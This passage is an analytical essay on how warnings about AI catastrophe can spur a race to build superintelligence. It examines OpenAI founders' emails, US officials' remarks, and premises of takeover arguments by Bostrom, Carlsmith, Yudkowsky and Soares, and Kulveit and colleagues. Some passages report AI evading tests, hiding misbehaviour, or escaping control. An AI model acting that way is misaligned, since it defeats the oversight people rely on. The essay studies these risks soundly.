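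An unnamed correspondent sent Alexander's essay to Musk in January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, accurately summarised its argument that if AI took off quickly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to succeeding, and Musk answered "Yup". The founders had taken a reason to keep secrets from an essay about the danger of building an AI that nobody could control.

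### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

A month later Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI company, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email was about salaries. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had asked whether to raise OpenAI's offers to researchers, and Musk told him to go higher. I know of no more direct record of someone inferring what a rival could do with AI and spending more money as a result.

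In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to do "to be in the business of building safe AGI". One item was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The phrase overstates the plan, since one of the two chips he had in mind would only have brought OpenAI almost level with Google, though exclusive access to the other would have put it far ahead of everyone. Gregory notes in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that less than a week after receiving the list, Musk urged American governors to regulate AI before it was too late.

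By September the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control. OpenAI (2024) published the 20 September email in which Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough.

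The email treats control of the company as control of the AGI. Musk did the same when he described a board of about 16 people that might end up "deciding the fate of the world". Nobody in the exchange considers that the board might be unable to control the AGI, whoever its members were.

They had not forgotten the possibility altogether. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in a close race. In the same email he asked for custom hardware, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the beginning of 2017. He also wrote that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety within three years, at least in broad strokes. Someone who believed that should want OpenAI to be large and everyone else to be slow, which reconciles his concern about a race with his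 plans for growth.

Musk left the board soon afterwards and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The founders had wanted to stop a single company from controlling AGI, and their efforts produced two more companies trying to build it.

### Washington

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a Manhattan Project-style government programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, the first of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

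The recommendation refers to "acquiring" the system, as an air force would acquire a bomber. A system that could surpass the sharpest minds at every task could presumably outwit the officials who had acquired it, but the recommendation doesn't mention this problem or cite any warning of catastrophe. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, a claim that isn't specific to AI and would also apply to steam engines.

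Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against a pause on 8 September 2026, in a week when several people at the leading companies called for a slower race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". Brockman had written that winning doesn't matter if everyone dies. Both men thought AI would be powerful enough to make other concerns trivial, but Bessent spoke as if a country would win.

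Bessent already held this view in June, before September's warnings, when he called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His September remark may also have been partly bargaining. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) treats it as part of the build-up to talks with Beijing. By November he was promoting a dialogue with China on "superintelligence", the administration's word for AI. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He seems to have thought that control required some work, but not that the difficulty was a reason to slow down.

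President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on 14 September. In the rest of the post, reported by Ewall-Wice (2026) in *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*, he attacked Amodei and others who had called for a slowdown, accusing them of a conspiracy that only China was happy about. So he knew of the warning, at least in outline, and had rejected it. He was also unusually explicit about control, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This was the third time in three days that he had dismissed calls for regulation, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.

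### The same power and the opposite conclusion

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bannon and Mullen both care about American power, so their signatures suggest that people who think in terms of national advantage can hear the warning without concluding that their country should build superintelligence first.

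Amodei recommended in 2024 that democracies use AI to gain military superiority. On 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. His opinion of AI's power had hardly fallen since 2024. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

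On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Earlier that month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

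These two cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Britain has no realistic chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and China is probably behind. A country in either position would want the leader to slow down, regardless of its own beliefs about control. An essay in a party journal is also not binding on anyone, and when Burnham asked for principles, he had not yet passed a law.

Two Anthropic researchers make a better comparison, because they worked at the same company and seem to have held similar beliefs. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon resigned in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by racing to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he thought the company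 was trying its best, and he stayed. The two probably disagreed about what one company, or one researcher, could change by stopping.

| Case | Affirms overwhelming power? | Assumes control? | Cites warnings as a source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | Yes | Not in the blog post; yes in the emails | Yes, *Superintelligence* |
| OpenAI's founders, 2016–18 | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI builds it | Indirectly; they discuss Alexander's essay |
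| US-China Commission, 2024 | Yes | Yes, without saying so | No |
| Bessent, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, with some work | No |
| Trump, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, by a strong president | No, he attacks them |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Yes | No | It is a warning itself |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes | Not without more work | He gives warnings himself |
| Burnham, November 2026 | Yes | No, it needs an agreement | He gives one himself |
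| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Yes | No | It is a warning itself |

Everyone in the table thinks AI will be enormously powerful, so that belief can't explain why some wanted to race and others to slow down. Their beliefs about whether AI can be controlled match the difference much better. Some of this match is automatic, because anyone who asks for restraint on grounds of safety has to say that control is in doubt. The decision to race or slow down may also have influenced the belief about control. Altman became more confident of control between February and June 2015, and the main change in that time seems to be that he now had a project to recruit for.

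### How much racing the warnings caused

The cases show that people do draw the controller inference, sometimes explicitly in writing. We can't tell from them how much racing the warnings caused, because we don't know what the same people would have done if nobody had warned them.

The best evidence for a large effect comes from Altman. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, but his claim is consistent with the emails. Gregory likewise argues that the people most worried about AI ended up accelerating it.

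Even so, Google was already in the race. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that its Google Brain team had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, when OpenAI had 600. The warnings may have determined who joined Google in the race, and when, more than whether anyone did. If there had been a 30% chance each year of somebody founding a comparable rival without them, the average wait would have been a little over three years. With an 80% chance, it would have been 15 months. I don't see how anyone could find out which figure is closer to the truth.

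The case is weaker still for governments. None of the three American examples includes a catastrophe argument for racing, and all three have simpler explanations. Axios (2025) reported that the commission's proposal came amid a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, which did not begin with AI. Demonstrations of what AI can do also make it attractive to governments. In the week of Bessent's remark, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A treasury secretary would have concluded from that news alone that AI was worth having. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which Musk forwarded to his co-founders when it came out, was about farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance.

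Some of the people racing to build AI may never have heard the catastrophe argument, or may have heard it only as a slogan. Holden Karnofsky has reported hearing the inference from people he had tried to warn. That is closer to direct evidence, but it comes from one person's conversations.

Stated motives are also difficult to interpret. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified at the 2026 trial that he and his co-founders hadn't thought AGI could be "under the control of any one person". But he had competed with Musk to run the company. In the 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had stopped them from objecting to Musk's terms sooner. Axios' *In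 Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) concluded from the documents that power struggles had quickly consumed OpenAI's leaders. The jury didn't decide whose motives were better, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

Private emails are better evidence than speeches, since the founders had no public to impress. But the public has seen only some of them. Many came out in the lawsuit, and OpenAI selected others to publish, with redactions, in its own defence. Fear of a dictator could also be useful in private. Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was the moral high ground. I think the founders sincerely feared what DeepMind might do and also wanted to be in charge themselves. The inference suits people in that position because it lets them see their wish to be in charge as a duty.

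### Whether China was racing

Bessent justified not pausing with a claim about China that little evidence supports. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that claims of a US-China race to superintelligence went beyond the evidence that China was taking part. Chinese policy had concentrated on using AI across the economy. In 2018, he and Stephen Cave had warned that talk of a race for strategic advantage could help start one.

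Rendall and colleagues similarly judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They cite newer work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors on technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company that would like less domestic regulation can use the threat of a foreign rival to argue for it.

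The argument has limits. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's goal in 2025, and Chinese models were only months behind American ones in late 2026. A secret government programme would leave little public evidence. The Qiushi essay can support either side. It shows that people close to the party leadership fear superintelligence, but also that they now take it seriously, and officials who take it seriously may decide they want it.

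If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, though, American officials were attributing the inference to a rival that had not drawn it. The Manhattan Project began in much the same way. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that the Germans were not close to building one, but the work at Los Alamos went on. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined only to deter Hitler, was almost the only scientist to leave.

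## Which premises of catastrophe arguments carry the implication

When Rotblat left Los Alamos, he had changed his mind about Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, but not about how powerful the bomb would be. Catastrophe arguments about AI also combine several premises, and listeners often accept only some of them. Whether a warning encourages a race can therefore depend on which ones they accept.

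### One premise at a time

The earlier calculation provides a test for each premise. For a listener with no rivals who thinks that AI is controllable (c = 0.9) but doubts that an AI able to overpower everyone is attainable (p = 0.1), trying to build one is worth p × (6c − 5) = 0.04. If the listener accepts a single premise of a catastrophe argument, changes no other belief, and this value rises, the premise has made them keener to build.

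The premise that AI would have overwhelming capability makes listeners keener to control it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book, lists this premise separately as "Superpower", the claim that a superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to bring everything on Earth, including people, under its control. Accepting this premise raises p, and therefore the expected prize. A listener might also infer that such an AI would be hard to restrain, but that takes a further step.

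More modest claims about capability can have the same effect. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that even a specialised system could be very dangerous if it excelled at hacking or manipulating people. A party strategist who reads that such a system could swing an election has a reason to want one.

Concentration means that one AI system gets far ahead of all the others. Without it, someone who controlled a superintelligence might only be level with a dozen other controllers. If the listener values that position at a tenth of the full prize, and the loss from an escape is still 5, building is worth about −0.04. Accepting concentration changes this to +0.04. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because a dozen systems in different hands might help contain one that escaped.

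Permanence also makes building more attractive to the confident listener, even though it raises both the prize and the loss. If both become 100 times as large, the value of building rises from 0.04 to 4 for that listener, while someone only 70% confident of control becomes 100 times as reluctant to build. Speed could give the builder a lasting lead but also makes control harder, so its effect depends on how much it lowers the listener's confidence.

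The claim that AI would have goals of its own should make the listener less keen to build it, because such an AI may not follow orders. If c falls to 0.8, building is worth −0.02. But listeners can misunderstand a warning that the AI's goals "may differ from ours" by taking "ours" to mean humanity's and assuming that an AI built by their own side would share their side's goals.

Serious critics of the premise give them some support. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that AI might learn human values about as well as it has learned what human faces look like, and it rarely makes basic mistakes with faces, such as leaving out the nose. Nobody knows how closely an AI's values must match human values for it to be safe.

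Grace also doubts that companies will want AI that pursues a goal with complete consistency. A system might try to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, as a good executive would, without ever building technology to manipulate everybody's brains. Such AI would suit Walmart better than a would-be ruler, because conquering the world would probably require strange new routes to the goal, and Grace wouldn't expect the least goal-directed of these systems to find them.

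Deception lowers the listener's confidence by weakening the evidence for it. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria randomised the test conditions, they evolved to reproduce faster only some of the time, which let some of them pass. These organisms understood nothing about Ofria or his aims, so an AI might not need much sophistication to pass a test it ought to fail.

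A listener whose confidence comes from having brilliant engineers rather than from tests may be unmoved by this premise. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, points out that if good behaviour is always compatible with hidden hostility, no amount of testing could rule hostility out, and people might already have built a hostile AI without knowing it. Some listeners will treat this as a reason to ignore the premise. Others may notice that an AI able to fool its developers could also fool an enemy's generals, which makes controlling such an AI slightly more attractive.

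The difficulty of control lowers c most directly. Carlsmith observes that if nobody could build reliable planes, we would expect people to stop flying, not to keep dying in crashes. But if control is difficult rather than impossible, the difficulty can encourage someone who has a rival to hurry. Karnofsky notes in *How to make the best of the most important century?* that a person worried about misaligned AI might still favour haste, so that one country could gain a large enough lead to take its time over safety.

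| Premise | Raises the prize? | Lowers the chance of collecting it? | Effect on a confident listener with no rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming capability | Yes | Only if the listener reasons further | Keener |
| Concentration in one system | Yes | No | Keener |
| Permanence | Yes, and raises the loss too | No | Keener |
| Speed | Yes | Yes | Depends on how far confidence falls |
| Deception | A little | Yes | Usually less keen |
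| Goals of its own | No | Yes | Less keen, unless they expect the AI to share their goals |
| Difficulty of control | No | Yes | Less keen |

### Four arguments compared

Bostrom's 2014 argument relies heavily on premises that enlarge the prize. Philosophical Disquisitions reconstructs it from three theses:

- The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage by being first.
- It could have almost any final goal.
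- Whatever its goal, it would probably want to acquire resources without limit.

The AI in these arguments could have both the power and a reason to do things that would wipe out humanity. Only the premise that it would seek resources gives much reason to hesitate to someone who expects to control what they build. To that person, the thesis about being first seems almost like an argument for racing.

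Bostrom denies that control would be easy, but he argues this in separate steps that a listener might never reach. According to the argument map, he rejects confinement because a superintelligence would probably see ways of influencing the world that people had missed. He concludes that only choosing its motives has a chance of preventing a takeover. A government with excellent engineers may take this to be a research problem whose solution would give that government control of the world.

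The map also includes an argument for starting early that doesn't depend on anyone wanting power. Society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and an effort that starts early will take longer to succeed. Starting soon would therefore leave more time to prepare.

Carlsmith's argument requires a much smaller prize. It has six steps:

1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would do for it, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power.
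2. They have strong reasons to build and use it.
3. AI that merely looks attractive to use is much easier to make than AI that would never seek power against its makers' wishes.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause enormous damage.
5. Their efforts add up until nearly everyone has lost power for good.
6. That loss is a catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022.

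None of these steps requires a fast takeoff or a single dominant system. Carlsmith notes that humans have power over chimpanzees even though no one human rules the world. If many AI systems pushed people aside in the same way, a person who had controlled one of them would never have been close to ruling everyone. Controlling one could still offer more ordinary rewards, such as profit, prestige, and power for oneself, one's company or one's country.

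Carlsmith lists these among the reasons why people would deploy a dangerous system. The argument therefore includes a weak form of the controller inference, as a mistake Carlsmith expects people to make. To illustrate the temptation, Carlsmith imagines scientists creating chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and keeping them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees would design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. Some people would use them anyway, and those who refused would lose elections or fall behind their military competitors.

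A listener can accept Carlsmith's premises that powerful AI is feasible and very useful, but reject his premise that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI. The premises they have accepted are only reasons to build powerful AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to rule out the implication that a controller could overpower everyone else in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because "anyone" includes the person hearing the argument. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, their central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. But they also assert its power as strongly as Bostrom does. Their sixth chapter is called "We'd Lose", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, explains why trying to counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligence would be so risky. A general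 who read only this chapter would learn that the technology could defeat humanity.

Suppose the book raises p to 0.6. A listener who also accepts its claim about control, and lowers c to 5%, values building at about −2.8, while one who accepts only the claim about power values it at +0.24. Few arguments discourage building more when accepted in full, but a listener who dismisses the claim about control can still infer that whoever controls such an AI could overpower everyone else. The book's prediction also concerns AI built with anything like current techniques, so a developer who believes it has found better techniques can claim to be an exception.

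Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that involves no seizure of power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because almost nothing works without human labour. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and even a tyrant needs human police. If AI did nearly all of this work, companies and states would lose much of their reason to look after people. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits might come to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

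Throughout this process, each AI could do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. A listener who is 99% sure of controlling their own AI could therefore use that confidence to reject the conclusions of the other three arguments, but not this one. Owning the AI might not preserve anyone's power either. The English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

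The argument still gives states a reason to compete at adopting AI, but it offers nobody the prospect of overpowering everyone else. States that give AI more power in defence and administration may gain an advantage over those that rely on people. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials, if successfully controlled, would take no bribes and build no power bases of their own, which many rulers would find attractive. A country that gave up these benefits to preserve its citizens' influence could fall behind the others.

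Gradual scenarios have critics too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that they rely on an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress.

### The friend who accepted half the warning

Karnofsky's account of how warnings misfire, in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), involves the same split between premises. In his simplified story, someone who wants a friend to care about AI risk plans to argue (a) that AI could become extremely powerful within our lifetimes and (b) that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about (b) without believing some version of (a), so the speaker starts with (a). But (a) is also easier to understand, so the friend accepts it, doesn't take in (b), and goes on to help the right people build powerful AI first.

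In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has adopted the "competition frame", which is mainly about who builds powerful AI. The speaker hoped to convey the "caution frame", in which a furious race could leave everyone worse off. The two frames often lead to opposite actions. People in the competition frame tend to favour speeding up their own side and treating foreign rivals as adversaries, while people in the caution frame want to slow down and build trust with those rivals.

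In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky gave several reasons to expect people to overrate the competition frame. They find it more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to prevent an impersonal accident, they are too sure which side is good, and helping one side win can be lucrative. But he took both frames seriously and was unsure which was more important.

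Which frame people adopt depends a good deal on their beliefs about control. Karnofsky observed that people who think alignment will be easy are often more interested in competition, while those who think it will be very hard strongly favour caution. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, so a minister could find a specialist to support almost any policy.

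Karnofsky says he has seen something like the story happen in "multiple significant instances". He also says he shouldn't give specific examples, so nobody can check them. He worries most about national security officials, because he sees government culture as obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and comparatively uninterested in dangers to the whole world.

He advises against spreading two messages by themselves. The first is that AI will be enormously important and may arrive soon. The second is that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how. The second is a problem because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important", and because people who understand the danger poorly may decide too soon that it has passed and that developers can go at full speed.

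Karnofsky would prefer people to hear that a misaligned AI could harm the people who build it, which is a reason to move slowly and work together. A general warning about danger can sound like a reason to build powerful AI first. He also wants people to understand how an AI could acquire dangerous goals, why evidence of safety might mislead, and why developers should have to demonstrate safety before deploying powerful systems. He recommends repeated conversations with people who know the speaker rather than slogans that spread widely, and he wants listeners to understand the argument well enough to defend it in detail.

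Karnofsky faced this problem himself when he wrote a series of essays about how AI could make this the most important century in history. In a footnote on his blog, Cold Takes, he describes his precautions. He chose a title about a century because he expected that time frame to be less exciting to the readers who worried him most. He raised the danger of misaligned AI before discussing how soon transformative AI might arrive, and ended the series with a piece against being too eager to act. He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out. He doesn't claim to have got every trade-off right, but he rejects the view that efforts to raise awareness have done more harm than good. He thinks that without them, almost nobody would be paying attention to the major risks.

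### Saying that nobody could control it

One way to prevent the friend's mistake is to make loss of control the main point of the warning, as Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute does in his essay *Control Inversion*. Its subtitle, as given on the website of Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, says that the AI agents people are racing to create would "absorb power, not grant it". A tool gives its user power, but Aguirre argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will give users less power and take more for itself, which makes a race to superintelligence self-defeating.

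This wording has an advantage over Karnofsky's (a) and (b) because a listener who accepts that AI would absorb its controller's power can't also conclude that it would make the controller powerful. But a listener may not accept the argument. Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarised Aguirre's essay in November 2025, and Anthropic went on building more capable models.

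An AI's uncontrollability is harder to explain than its power. A demonstration can show that an AI is good at mathematics or hacking, but to understand why it might turn on its makers, people have to follow a chain of reasoning about training, goals and incentives. Karnofsky worries that this concern can sound like lazy anthropomorphism.

Listeners who want to build AI have a motive to discount the premise that humans will lose control of it before they discount any other. They can already see the power, whereas the loss of control lies in the future and might never happen to them. Training could make this premise even easier to dismiss. Karnofsky imagines that developers respond to some alarming incidents by training AI systems not to misbehave, and that incidents become less common because the systems have learned to hide their misbehaviour. The public concludes that the problem is solved.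 Anyone who had said flatly that AI was uncontrollable would then seem to have been wrong.

The flat claim may also go beyond what anyone knows. A Lawfare article calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven and lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Carlsmith, who takes the danger very seriously, gave a probability far below certainty.

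But a speaker doesn't need certainty to deter the listener in the calculation. Suppose a warning raises p to 0.6 and convinces a listener who was 90% confident of control that there is a chance x that nobody could control such an AI. Their confidence falls to 0.9 × (1 − x), and building stops being worthwhile once x exceeds about 7%. For this listener, the claim "nobody has shown that anyone could control it" might be enough, and it is much easier to defend than "nobody could control it". A listener with a rival is harder to deter, because doubt about control may not stop a race unless the rival might hold back too.

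Some arguments against racing can persuade people who never doubt that they would keep control of their AI. Rendall and colleagues put two older dangers before loss of control: a rival might win the race, and the race might cause a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider states that care only about their own interests, and argue that racing faces severe problems even if we accept key parts of its advocates' worldview. A defence ministry that doesn't take rogue AI seriously may still listen to an argument about losing to China or provoking it to attack.

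### Leaving out the power

The opposite remedy is to warn about AI without mentioning how powerful it could be. This avoids drawing attention to what someone could gain by controlling it, but it also leaves out the reason for concern. Karnofsky's speaker started with AI's power because the friend wouldn't otherwise care about the danger.

The calculation shows the same problem. Suppose building the AI would also earn a commercial profit worth 0.1, whether or not it ever became able to overpower anyone. A listener who is 70% confident of control and puts p at 0.1 values the project at −0.08 + 0.1 = +0.02, and builds it. If the listener learns how powerful the AI could become and raises p to 0.6, the value falls to −0.38, and they don't build it. Leaving out AI's power therefore avoids encouraging listeners who are more confident of control, but it also fails to warn doubtful listeners like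 this one.

It also means withholding something the speaker believes to be true and important. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, children's safety, disinformation and cybersecurity but didn't repeat his 2015 warning about humanity's survival. Those are real problems, but a legislator who heard only that list would have had little reason to consider stopping anyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the difference as evidence that AI executives are two-faced, so the omission also lost Altman some trust.

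Staying silent about AI's power would also hide very little, since most governments probably already know about it. A scientist who left it out of a warning would lose the chance to explain that this power could also make AI impossible to control.

Carlsmith's argument needs capable AI, but not an intelligence explosion or a single system that dominates the world. A speaker can leave out these especially tempting possibilities without weakening the argument. That is reasonable if the speaker considers them unlikely or has no firm opinion. But a speaker who expects an intelligence explosion within two years can't honestly leave it out, because that expectation is their main reason for thinking there is so little time.
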